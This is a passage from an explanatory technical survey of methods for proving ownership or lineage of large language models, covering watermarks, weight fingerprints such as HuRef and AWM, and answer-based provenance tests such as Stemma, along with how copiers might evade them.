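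The low threshold does help an honest owner, whose claim can survive even if an operator blocks most of the expected answers. In the test of ten schemes, 95% of 128 Chain and Hash prompts failed under the lenient check, leaving about six matches. If an unmarked model matched one prompt in 1,000, six matches would occur by chance about five times in a billion tests. If it matched one in 100, which is more plausible when the answer can appear anywhere in the reply, they would occur about twice in 1,000 tests.

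Russinovich and colleagues also trained the pairs under varied hidden instructions, then tested them under instructions that change a model's style, such as one to talk like a pirate. Questions made of random tokens kept more than 99% of their strength, and natural questions kept 83% on average. Under similar instructions, the success rate of Scalable Fingerprinting's default form fell from 100% to below 10%. When GPT-4o paraphrased every reply, only two of the ten Chain and Hash answers still matched, just enough to claim ownership.

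### iSeal: a judge who holds the prompts

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to work even when the operator edits the model's answers or trains a copy to forget trigger pairs that an owner has revealed in court.

Before release, a registration authority draws a random key and uses it to build an encoder, a small network that turns text into a scrambled code. The owner trains the model to turn the code back into the original text. The encoder stays outside the model, so copying the weights doesn't reveal it. In a dispute, the judge encodes a text not exposed in earlier cases, sends the code to the suspect service and compares the reply with the text. A copied model should reproduce the text, but an unrelated one shouldn't be able to.

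The reply doesn't have to match the text exactly, because the judge measures how much wording they share and an error-correcting code repairs some of the operator's changes. Xiong and colleagues report a 100% success rate on 12 models with up to 13 billion weights, against more than ten attacks, including deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing. Training a model to forget one disclosed pair didn't stop the others from working, and no guessed key worked, even one that was almost correct.

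The watermark lowered scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Three of the four models lost one to three percentage points, and the fourth, Mistral 7B, fell from 64% to 55%.

The attacks on the answers all leave a reply for the judge to examine, but an operator could refuse to answer the coded prompts, which look nothing like normal messages. The operator in the ten-scheme test did this with MergePrint's prompts. The encoder is simpler than standard encryption. When Xiong and colleagues replaced it with AES, a widely used cipher, the model learned to decode at most 2% of the texts with the same amount of training. Their proof of secrecy assumes a linear encoder and an attacker who has seen only a few examples.

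### NeuralMark: a hashed key for marks in the weights

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) presents NeuralMark, a method that uses a hash to protect watermarks the owner reads from the weights. It addresses two attacks. A forger leaves the weights unchanged and computes a key that makes them appear to contain the forger's message. An overwriter trains a new watermark into the model to try to destroy the old one.

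A false claimant can forge a watermark in some older schemes by choosing a message and then adjusting the secret key until the weights appear to contain that message. In NeuralMark, the message is the hash of the key, so changing the key also changes the message unpredictably.

The message also determines which weights carry the mark. Suppose a layer has 16 weights, the owner's message is 1010 and an attacker's is 0110. Each party repeats its message along the row and keeps the weights that line up with a 1. The owner keeps the odd-numbered weights, and the attacker keeps weights 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15, so they share four. Each party then repeats the step on the weights it kept. The owner ends up with weights 1, 5, 9 and 13, and the attacker with 3, 6, 11 and 14, so the two marks no longer overlap. With random messages, each round halves the expected share of the owner's chosen weights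 that the attacker also chooses. After the four rounds that Yao and colleagues normally use, that share would be only about one in 16.

The NeuralMark paper reports tests on 11 image classifiers and two small language models, GPT-2 small and medium. The mark was readable in the GPT-2 models and did them little harm, but the main forging and overwriting tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier. In those tests, forgers could make two older schemes show any message they chose, while ten random forgeries of NeuralMark matched only about half the bits, as expected by chance. Ten random attempts are a weak test, so the argument from the hash is better evidence here than the experiment.

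Every bit of NeuralMark's message remained readable after overwriting at up to 1,000 times the usual strength. In three older schemes, only 50–59% of the bits still matched. More aggressive training destroyed NeuralMark's message but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 94% to 75%.

These results may not carry over to a large language model. The message also selects weights by position, as in LineageMark, so an attacker could probably hide the mark by reordering a layer's units.

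### Two marks in one model

A hash doesn't stop a thief from training a genuine second mark into the model. Suppose developers A and B both claim to own the model behind a service. Each sends it ten secret questions. A gets seven matches and B gets ten, both far above chance. B's higher score doesn't show that B came first, because an older mark has often been through more training and may have faded.

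The scores have several possible explanations. B may have copied A's model and added its own watermark, or A may have done the same with B's. Someone may have merged the two models. Both claims may also be true, if one developer openly built on the other's model.

Dated commitments would rule out some of these histories. Before release, each developer can publish a hash of its questions, answers, threshold and model weights through a service that records the date. The hash keeps the contents secret, but the developer can't change them later without changing the hash. If A's commitment dates from January and the disputed model appeared in July, A didn't invent the questions to fit that model. The commitment has to cover the weights because otherwise it shows only that A had a list of questions in January.

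*DAWN* (2019) treats the model with the earliest commitment as the original. This rule can favour someone who steals an unregistered model and registers it first. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proposes audit rules for networks that process graphs. If more than one claim passes, its auditor reports an inconclusive result instead of naming an owner. The auditor also considers training records, signed files and release dates.

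Dates also don't protect against false evidence that a claimant prepares in advance. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made trigger images that fool many independently trained image classifiers, including ones the claimant has never seen. With a moderate threshold, the false claims passed under all six ownership schemes they tested. One target was Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, although they knew nothing about how Amazon had trained it.

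A judge can expose a false ownership claim by testing the claimant's triggers on unrelated models, since triggers that match every model can't show which one the claimant owns. The judge can also choose the triggers, much as iSeal's registration authority does. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows that an operator can make a weaker model pass as a stronger one, so fingerprints that rely only on a model's answers need similar care.

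Earlier copies of the model can help show which mark was added first. If B built on A's release, A should have a copy with only A's mark, while B's copies should contain both. Yao and colleagues rely on this difference, but it assumes that B can't remove A's mark. B might remove it with MEraser and present the cleaned copy as the original. A dated copy from before either developer added a mark would be better evidence. A's release should differ from it by little more than A's mark, and B would struggle to produce a copy of the same age.

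Training records are harder to fake. The developer who trained the model should have logs, training data and saved copies of the model from early in training, when it could barely write. A thief with only the finished weights would have to fabricate a believable training history. *PoLO* (2025) builds such evidence into the model by adding a chain of watermarks during training.

If these records support A, B's mark still suggests that the service got the model through B and not directly from A's release. Whether B was allowed to pass it on depends on A's licence, which neither mark can show.

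## Fingerprints read from unmarked weights: HuRef and AWM

An investigator with access to a suspect model's weights can compare them with those of the claimed source, even if the owner added no mark before release. A hostile operator can remove a mark without making the model work any worse, but discarding the copied weights would remove what makes the copy valuable.

### Why related models stay close

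Training from scratch starts from random numbers, while fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and changes them in small steps. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. Suppose a typical weight has a size of 0.02, and fine-tuning moves each weight by about 0.001 in a direction unrelated to its value. The similarity between the old and new weights is then:

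0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.001²) = 0.999

Even if every weight moved by 0.02, the similarity would still be 0.71. Two unrelated lists of billions of random numbers have a similarity very close to zero.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared Llama 2 7B with models that other developers had trained from it. The similarity was 0.999 for Vicuna after 370 million tokens of further training, 0.93 for a Chinese version after 13 billion, and 0.53 for Code Llama after 500 billion.

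Separately trained models don't become close in this way, even if they share an architecture. Each starts from its own random initial weights, and *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) found that this starting point leaves a trace that lasts through large-scale pretraining and later adaptation. The order of units within a layer is also arbitrary, so a unit that responds to a certain pattern in one model is unlikely to have a counterpart in the same position in another.

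*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this lack of order to calculate a p-value. If two models were trained separately, shuffling the units of one gives a version that was just as likely to arise. An investigator can make 999 shuffled versions and check whether the original is more similar to the other model than every shuffled version is. With unrelated models, this would happen by chance in one test out of 1,000. The paper tests 21 models with Llama 2's architecture, including 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and nine independent models. The p-values for related models were extremely small. But a copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units before publishing the model, because the published order is then no closer to the source than any other.

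### One model in different coordinates

A small example shows why shuffling defeats a direct comparison. Take a layer with two inputs, two units and two outputs. W₁ connects the inputs to the units, with one column for each unit, and W₂ connects the units to the outputs, with one row for each unit. Semicolons separate the rows:

W₁ = [3 1; −1 3] and W₂ = [2 0; 1 1]

Swapping the two units means swapping the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂:

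W₁′ = [1 3; 3 −1] and W₂′ = [1 1; 2 0]

The layer still gives the same outputs, but the cosine similarity between W₁ and W₁′ is zero because the products of their matching entries sum to 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0. The two matrices would look unrelated in a direct comparison.

Rotating coordinates can have the same effect in the attention layers. There, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key for each token, and uses only the products of queries and keys. Suppose the query matrix Q has the same numbers as W₁, and the key matrix is K = [2 1; 0 1]. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives:

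Q′ = [−1 3; −3 −1] and K′ = [−1 2; −1 0]

The cosine similarity between Q and Q′ is again zero, but QKᵀ and Q′K′ᵀ both equal [7 1; 1 3], where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns, so attention works exactly as before. In the swapped layer, W₁W₂ and W₁′W₂′ both equal the same matrix.

### HuRef: comparing products of weights

*Human-Readable Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduced HuRef, a method that uses three products like these for each layer: the query and key matrices, the value and output matrices, and the two feed-forward matrices.

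These products cancel changes inside a layer, but a copier can also shuffle the coordinates of the hidden state, which all the layers share. HuRef therefore multiplies each product on both sides by the embeddings of selected tokens. For the queries and keys, this gives:

M = E × Q × Kᵀ × Eᵀ

Each row of E is the embedding of one token. Shuffling the hidden-state coordinates rearranges E and the weight matrices in ways that cancel out, so M stays the same. The investigator computes these tables for both models and measures their cosine similarity.

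After Tang and colleagues shuffled Llama-3.1-8B in every way they could, direct comparison with the original gave a similarity of 0.04, while HuRef still gave a score of 1.00.

Zeng and colleagues also wanted a fingerprint that developers could publish without revealing their weights. They trained a network to turn the tables into input for an image generator, which produces a picture of a dog. Models with the same base get similar pictures, but an investigator would rely on the numerical comparison to make an accusation.

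HuRef tested whether a copier could escape detection by training the weights away from their original direction. Continued training with an added penalty for staying close to that direction damaged the model. This supports the idea that a working copy has to stay near its source, but a long run of useful training can still move the weights far away.

HuRef works poorly after such long runs. In Tang and colleagues' tests, its score for Code Llama was 0.02, while direct comparison gave 0.53. This is probably because every product combines several changed matrices. As a rough estimate, if each of the four factors in M had a similarity of 0.5, the product's similarity would be about 0.5⁴, or 0.06.

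### REEF: comparing activations

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, avoid comparing weights by running both models on the same 200 texts and comparing their hidden states. For each model, they make a table of how similar the hidden state for each text is to the hidden state for every other. Shuffling or rotating the coordinates leaves this table unchanged. They then compare the two tables with a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

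CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K and L are the two tables, and HSIC measures how closely their entries vary together after centring. In the original tests on Llama 2 7B, derived models had an average similarity of 0.96 and unrelated ones 0.24.

Later tests found much higher scores for unrelated models, partly for a statistical reason. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each representing 200 texts with 8,192 coordinates per text, and got a CKA of 0.976. With so many coordinates, each text is nearly perpendicular to every other. This alone makes the two similarity tables look alike, because both have large values on the diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere. A corrected version of CKA that ignores the diagonal gave 0.001.

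Even after the correction, seven unrelated language models still had an average similarity of 0.69. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the models' weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore seems to make unrelated models represent texts in similar ways, probably because they learn from similar data. In one comparison, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than to its own assistant version.

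REEF normally treats a score above 0.5 as a match. At that threshold, it recognised all 98 related pairs in Tang and colleagues' main test but also wrongly flagged all 672 unrelated pairs. This is compatible with REEF's perfect result in the SEAL comparison, where Dai and colleagues checked only whether derived models scored higher than six unrelated ones.

### AWM: matching the coordinates first

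Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, return to the weights. Their method, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, puts the two models' coordinates in the same order and then compares individual matrices, so it doesn't combine the changes to several matrices as HuRef does. AWM works in six steps:

1. The investigator finds the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies and takes those tokens' rows from the embedding tables.
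2. The investigator computes the cosine similarity between every column of one table and every column of the other. Each column corresponds to one hidden-state coordinate.
3. An algorithm pairs the columns one to one so that the total similarity, ignoring minus signs, is as high as possible.
4. If a pair's similarity is negative, the investigator reverses the sign of one column.
5. The investigator applies the same order and signs to one model's query and key matrices.
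6. For each layer, the investigator compares the two query matrices and the two key matrices with corrected CKA, then averages the results over all layers, again ignoring minus signs.

The third step is an assignment problem, which means matching two groups for the best total result. Suppose column a₁ has similarities of 0.9 with b₁ and −0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.85 with b₁ and −0.1 with b₂. The algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65 in absolute value, and reverses the sign of b₂. Taking the best single match first would pair a₁ with b₁ and leave a₂ with b₂, for a total of 1.0. About 100 shared tokens are enough for this step in AWM. Luan and colleagues match columns in a similar way to read their customer identifiers.

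AWM doesn't have to undo rotations inside the query and key matrices before the final comparison, because they don't change CKA. In the small example, K = [2 1; 0 1] and its rotated version K′ = [−1 2; −1 0] differ, but KKᵀ and K′K′ᵀ are both [5 1; 1 1]. CKA still depends on the order of the rows, so AWM has to match the coordinates first.

Correcting CKA for bias also separates derived models from unrelated ones more clearly. After supervised fine-tuning, derived models were on average 356 standard deviations above the unrelated ones with corrected CKA, compared with 18 for ordinary CKA.

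Zeng and colleagues applied shuffling, sign changes, rescaling and rotations of the queries and keys to five models, and AWM gave every altered copy a score of 100%. They argue that a copier can't rotate the shared hidden-state coordinates without changing the model's answers, because each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor. But a copier could first move those factors into the next matrices, and the rotation would then leave the answers unchanged. It would also make each column of the embedding table a mixture of all the old ones, so AWM's pairing would probably fail. An investigator who suspected this could estimate the rotation from the shared tokens' embeddings and reverse it before running AWM.

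### Where AWM draws the line

AWM has no fixed threshold. Zeng and colleagues compare a pair's score s with the scores of pairs known to be unrelated:

|Z| = |s − μ| / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unrelated pairs' scores. The unrelated pairs came from ten separately trained models of about seven billion weights and ten of about 13 billion, which made 45 pairs at each size. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.26 for the larger ones. The original LLaMA and Llama 2 have similar architectures and the same developer, but their seven-billion-weight versions scored only 0.81. The highest score was 1.5, for two versions of OpenLLaMA.

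Sixty derived models scored at least 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated models. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, so the lowest-scoring derived model scored about 3.8 points. Any threshold between 1.5 and 3.8 points would have separated all 150 pairs correctly.

With such a threshold, the true positive rate was 100% and no unrelated pair matched. The AUC was 1.0, compared with 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. Each comparison took less than 30 seconds on an Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card.

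The large z-scores don't translate directly into tiny error rates. The OpenLLaMA pair scored about four standard deviations above the average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, that should happen only about three times in 100,000, yet it happened among 90 pairs. Those 90 pairs are also too few to confirm a very low false positive rate, especially since they came from only 20 models. A score of 95 is still very hard to explain as an accidental match, but with a score of 4, an investigator should test many more unrelated models of the same type before accusing anyone.

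### AWM after heavy changes

The 60 derived models include ten for each of six kinds of change. Continued pretraining means long further training on general or specialised text. Multimodal extension adds the ability to process images, video or sound, and upcycling copies parts of a model to build a larger one in which only some parts are active at each step. The table gives the share of derived models that each method detected at an FPR of 1%, and AWM's lowest z-score in each group:

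| Change | HuRef | REEF | AWM | AWM's lowest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 343 |
| Continued pretraining | 50% | 20% | 100% | 135 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 60% | 100% | 355 |
| Multimodal extension | 100% | 0% | 100% | 290 |
| Pruning | 80% | 0% | 100% | 12 |
| Upcycling | 90% | 0% | 100% | 150 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed AWM's scores, which stayed above 99.9 out of 100 for all ten models in that group. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had little more effect, even though similar training had erased many trigger pairs and most of the red-green watermark. Those marks depend on small preferences in the model's behaviour, while AWM uses a large part of the model's weights.

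Continued pretraining has a larger effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which Alibaba trained on another 5.5 trillion tokens, had the lowest z-score in its group, at 135. This equals a score of about 38 out of 100, still far above the score of any unrelated pair. HuRef's z-score for the same model was 0.57, which is not evidence that the models are related.

The hardest case was Llama-3.2-1B, the model with about 3.8 points, which Meta made by pruning an eight-billion-weight Llama and training the result further. Other heavily pruned models were much easier to identify. Three versions of Sheared-LLaMA with 1.3 billion weights, all pruned from Llama 2 7B, had z-scores of almost 300 or more. Pruning alone therefore doesn't hide a model from AWM, but pruning combined with extensive retraining may.

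Nearly all of these developers openly named their source. Zeng and colleagues didn't test models trained to avoid detection by AWM, or models that had been both retrained and deliberately rearranged.

### Following a text through the layers

Tang and colleagues also developed a method of their own, TrFP, and tested it against merging and deliberate evasion. Instead of comparing hidden states, it measures how they change from one layer to the next, which they call a computational trajectory. For each text and layer, it records three numbers:

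- the size of the layer's change, divided by the length of the hidden state before it
- the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's
- the total distance from the first hidden state

Suppose the hidden state starts at (3, 4), moves to (3, 7) after one layer and to (7, 7) after the next. The first move has length 3 and the starting state has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6. The second ratio is 4 / 7.6, or about 0.53, 0.07 lower. The state is now 5 away from where it began. Shuffling or rotating the coordinates changes none of these lengths.

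The investigator standardises the numbers using 200 private texts and compares them between models at matching depths. Tang and colleagues count a similarity of at least 0.5 as a match. In their main test, TrFP recognised all 98 related pairs and rejected all 672 unrelated ones. HuRef also rejected every unrelated pair but missed about 6% of the related ones. Tang and colleagues didn't compare TrFP with AWM.

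TrFP's scores were 0.999 for Code Llama and about 0.88 for the 1.3-billion-weight versions of Sheared-LLaMA. AWM had recognised these models too. In a new test, Tang and colleagues compared EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merged model, with its three parents, and the similarities averaged 0.81. But all three parents descend from Mistral 7B, so the merged model might also have matched a relative of Mistral that wasn't part of the merge.

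To test deliberate evasion, they fine-tuned two models with LoRA for 1,000 steps while penalising similarity to the source. The simulated copier knew how TrFP worked but not which texts the owner would use. The similarity fell close to −1, the lowest possible value, on the copier's own texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private texts. Stronger penalties mainly harmed the models. The owner therefore has to keep the texts secret, like a watermark key. Full fine-tuning or a longer attack might still succeed.

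### Shared descent, but not who copied whom

A very high similarity between two models' weights is strong evidence that they share an ancestor. But the score is symmetric, so an investigator can't tell from it which model is the source. If models A and B match, B may be derived from A, A from B, or both from a third model. Two developers who each fine-tune Llama 2 will produce models that match, although neither copied the other.

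Adding C to the comparison helps, but it may not settle the order. If A and B are each one unit away from C, in perpendicular directions, they are √2, or about 1.4, units apart, and C appears to lie between them. The distances would be the same whether developers trained both A and B from C, or trained C from A and then B from C. Dated records can help settle the order, as they can in a dispute between two watermarks.

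NVIDIA trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek model whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen family. A weight comparison could link all three, but it wouldn't by itself show that NVIDIA got the weights through DeepSeek or that anyone used them without permission.

### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program that tries to trace such links across many models by comparing their architectures, vocabularies and weights. Companies that download open models rarely keep records of later changes, so they may not know what they are running.

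In August 2026, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don’t have passports*, used the kit's weight comparison on 37 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to the release documents, 22 of them started from Qwen weights, nine from NVIDIA's own weights and six from Meta's Llama. For each Nemotron model, the team found the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184 and counted how many belonged to the Qwen family:

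| Documented source of the weights | Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen models among the 15 closest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen models made up 12% of the catalogue, so they were clearly overrepresented near the Nemotron models built on Qwen. A random ordering of the three groups would produce a pattern this clear about once in 100,000 attempts.

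But this pattern is much weaker evidence about any single model than a high AWM score. Qwen models made up between one and five of the 15 closest models, both for models built on Qwen and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so an investigator who knew only this count often couldn't tell which group a model belonged to. Related Nemotron models may also have taken many of the 15 places, which would lower the Qwen count even when the kit identified the family correctly.

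The study also used a method from the company VAIL that compares models' output scores. Even for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, Qwen models made up 20.4% of the neighbours, more than the 14.9% expected from their share of VAIL's larger catalogue. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without containing any of Qwen's weights. Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

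They don't accept statistical similarity alone as proof of descent, and require documents that name the parent, a check of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis. That is sensible for their neighbour counts, but a near-perfect match between two large models' weights would leave little doubt about shared descent. NVIDIA had itself named Qwen as a source in this case. The weights would look the same if NVIDIA had kept this secret, and only the licence could show whether it had permission to use Qwen's weights.

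## Fingerprints read from an unmarked model's answers: provenance testing and Stemma

An owner who suspects that a paid service is running a copy of their model often has no access to the service's weights and may never have marked the model before releasing it. The owner can still compare the service's answers with the model's. Fine-tuning usually changes only part of a model's behavior, so a fine-tuned copy should answer more like its source than like other models.

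But answers reveal less than weights do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the many steps inside a model that compress numbers, so that quite different weights can produce the same output. Their method, ZeroPrint, swaps a few words in a prompt and measures how the answer changes. They calculate that these changes carry more information about a weight than the answer itself does, but the calculation covers only a single simplified unit of a network.

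### Agreement with the source and with control models

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares single tokens. The investigator gives the suspect model and its claimed source the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and counts how often the two choose the same next token. The sentences need several plausible continuations, since almost any model would finish "To be or not to" the same way.

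The agreement rate means little on its own. Among 57 small pretrained models in one of the benchmarks, the average pair agreed on 33% of prompts, while GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium agreed on 64%. The investigator therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with several control models, which should resemble the source in purpose and ability but have no part in the suspect's ancestry.

For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the source no more often than with that control. A z-test measures how strongly the data contradict this:

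z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2 × p × (1 − p) / T)

Here μ is the rate of agreement with the source, μᵢ is the rate for control i, p is the average of the two rates and T is the number of prompts. The investigator declares a match only if the source beats every control. Because there are several tests, Nikolić and colleagues adjust the thresholds with the Holm-Bonferroni method. With three controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/3, the next at most 0.05/2 and the largest at most 0.05.

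### How the choice of controls changes the verdict

Suppose the suspect is a coding assistant, the claimed source is also a coding model, and the investigator sends 1,000 prompts. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Model | Prompts on which it agrees with the suspect | z-score of the source's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed source | 480 | – | – |
| Control A, general | 350 | 5.9 | Below 0.00001 |
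| Control B, general | 380 | 4.5 | Below 0.00001 |
| Control C, general | 410 | 3.1 | 0.0008 |
| Control D, coding | 470 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

With only the general models A, B and C as controls, the investigator would declare a match. Adding control D reverses the verdict, because the source's lead over D could easily be chance. The general models were too weak a comparison, since the suspect may agree with the source only because both write code.

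Including D could cause the opposite mistake, hiding a real case of copying, if D were itself a fine-tuned copy of the source. D would then agree with the suspect for the same reason the source does.

Sending more prompts doesn't solve the problem. With 20,000 prompts and the same rates, the source's one-point lead over D would give a z-score of 2.0 and a p-value of 0.02, and the suspect would match again. Unrelated models rarely agree with a suspect at exactly the same rate, so a large enough test will find a significant difference between almost any two of them. The 5% limit applies to the claim that the suspect is more similar to the source than to the controls, not to the claim that it derives from the source.

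Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. They built one benchmark from ten well-known models with one to four billion weights and 100 models derived from them. A second had 531 smaller models, 383 of them derived. On the second benchmark, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall, the share of derived models that the test traced correctly, from 56% to 77%. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that were right, fell from 95% to 92%. With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90% across the two benchmarks.

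Those results used every pretrained model in the benchmark as a control. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55% on the first benchmark and below 10% on the second, which included specialised medical and coding models. Precision was close to 100% when the investigator suspected one particular source, but the wrong sources in that test were chosen at random, so they were seldom very similar to the true source.

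An investigator can also use fewer prompts by choosing them better. When Nikolić and colleagues drew 64 candidate prompts at a time and kept the one that best separated the known models, 500 prompts worked about as well as 3,000 random ones. But the selected prompts are not an independent random sample, so the formal error limit no longer holds.

### Stemma: looking for inherited mistakes

Comparing next tokens works poorly when the models receive their prompts in different formats, because an assistant may reply to an unfinished sentence, whereas its base model would continue it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which reduce any answer to one of a few options, however the model words it.

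Stemma calls the set of questions on which a model picks a given option that option's decision region. A derived model should inherit most of its source's regions. Nobody can test every question, so Stemma uses a small sample on which the source makes unusual mistakes. Correct answers are poor evidence of derivation because good models share them. The name comes from the family trees scholars draw for manuscripts, in which a rare reading shared by two copies suggests a common ancestor.

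The owner chooses the questions in five steps:

1. The owner takes 3,000 questions from MMLU, each with four options.
2. The source answers each question four times, with the options rotated so that each one appears once under every letter. The option it picks most often is its decision.
3. The owner keeps a question only if the source picks the same wrong option in more than half of the rotations and, on average, rates it at least as highly as any other.
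4. The owner drops the question if an unrelated background model, Phi-3.5-mini, makes the same mistake in at least half of the rotations.
5. The owner ranks the remaining questions, favouring those on which the source is most confident and the background model least often makes the same mistake, and keeps the top 40.

The suspect then answers these 40 questions in all four rotations, which takes 160 prompts. Another 100 questions are used to find a wording that the suspect answers clearly. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's decisions. If the suspect repeats the source's mistake on a question in three of the four rotations, that question adds three matches. An answer with no readable choice counts as a mismatch. The owner needs the source's probabilities to select the questions, but needs only text from the suspect.

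One comparison used Qwen2.5-7B as the source model. Its assistant version chose the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10, as many as random guessing would give. The gap was much smaller on 40 random MMLU questions, where the assistant version matched the source on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 21.

### Stemma's error rates

Zhang and colleagues tested 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, in seven groups from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Falcon and OLMo families. Each group had a pretrained model, its assistant version and six other descendants. They used the pretrained and assistant models as sources and compared each source with every other model, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs.

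Stemma's AUC was 0.967. At an FPR of 1%, it detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%), with at most six false matches. The detection rate depended mostly on how the questions were selected. It was 14% with random questions and 44% with only questions that the source got wrong. Adding the filters raised it to 67%, and adding the ranking raised it to 88%.

The table compares Stemma with four other tests that use only answers. In the realistic setting, each model received prompts in its recommended format. In the other, all the models received plain text:

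| Method | AUC, recommended formats | TPR at 1% FPR, recommended formats | AUC, plain text | TPR at 1% FPR, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10% | 0.652 | 4% |
| LLMPrint | 0.516 | 7% | 0.625 | 8% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19% | 0.807 | 13% |
| Model Provenance Testing | 0.556 | 19% | 0.988 | 82% |
| Stemma | 0.967 | 88% | 0.965 | 90% |

With plain text, Model Provenance Testing had a higher AUC than Stemma, so next tokens carry a strong signal of descent. But an owner testing a chat service can't choose the format. Even when the source was also an assistant and both models used chat formats, Model Provenance Testing detected only 33% of related pairs, while Stemma detected 86%.

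The comparison is somewhat unfair to Model Provenance Testing and LLMPrint. For Model Provenance Testing, Zhang and colleagues ranked pairs by their plain agreement rate and left out the control models that are central to the method. They ran LLMPrint with reduced settings to save computing time. They didn't compare Stemma with trigger pairs or any other inserted mark.

They also don't report separate results for fine-tuning, but their figures give a rough lower limit on Stemma's detection rate. In 44 of the 98 related pairs, the suspect was a version fine-tuned for a task or subject, by training either all the weights or only small added matrices. Stemma missed 12 of the 98 pairs. Even if all 12 were among these 44, it detected the other 32, or 73%. The benchmark doesn't show how this rate changes as fine-tuning gets longer.

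Changes in how a service runs the model had little effect on detection. Zhang and colleagues gave the assistant models hidden instructions, including one to imitate Stephen Hawking, asked them to reason step by step, added retrieved documents to the prompts and varied the sampling settings. Across 1,260 pairs, Stemma still detected 93.5% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%.

An owner can't assume the same error rate for a new model, because Zhang and colleagues set the 1% threshold on the same unrelated pairs they used to measure performance, and those pairs involve only 56 models. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone.

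### A list of possible sources

Both methods test a suspect model against one source at a time, or name the single closest candidate. When the suspect descends from model A through model B, the closest candidate is usually B, although A's licence may also apply.

The method from Qiu and colleagues, called the Model Provenance Set, returns a list instead. It starts with a pool of candidates and measures how far the suspect's answers are from each one's, using either next tokens or the meaning of the answers. It then repeats three steps:

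1. The investigator finds the closest remaining candidate and measures how far it stands out from the average.
2. For every prompt, the investigator shuffles the distances among the candidates at random and measures again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large a lead chance could produce.
3. If the real lead is too large to be chance, the candidate moves to the list. Otherwise the procedure stops.

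Suppose the suspect's next token differs from B's on 40% of prompts, from A's on 50%, and from those of eight other candidates on about 67%. The investigator adds B to the list first because it stands out most, then adds A because it stands out from the remaining eight. Those eight have similar rates, so the investigator stops and returns A and B.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, with an error limit of 5%, the list will contain every true source at least 95% of the time as the number of prompts grows without limit. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent, that no two candidates always give the same answers, and that the true sources are in the candidate pool.

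More importantly, the proof defines the true sources as the candidates with the smallest average distance from the suspect. The guarantee is therefore about similar behaviour, not descent. If an unrelated model were closest, it would count as the source. In the example, B alone has the smallest distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover A, even though A is a real ancestor.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the list becomes exactly right, with no innocent candidates. Every true source must be closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate, by a clear margin. The investigator is trying to find out whether this holds for a particular suspect.

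The method still did well in tests. When the pool held two true ancestors and 48 unrelated models, the list contained both ancestors in 96% of tests and averaged 2.1 models. These tests used 100,000 prompts with one-token answers, but 15,000 were enough when there was only one ancestor.

An investigator can use a list to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is less useful as an accusation because each model on it is only a possible source. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that an accused developer could use the first p-value as evidence of innocence. That value averaged more than 0.85 when no ancestor was in the pool and was near zero when one was. But a high value shows only that no candidate stood out. The real source might be missing from the pool, or fine-tuning might have hidden the resemblance.

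### Similar answers without shared weights

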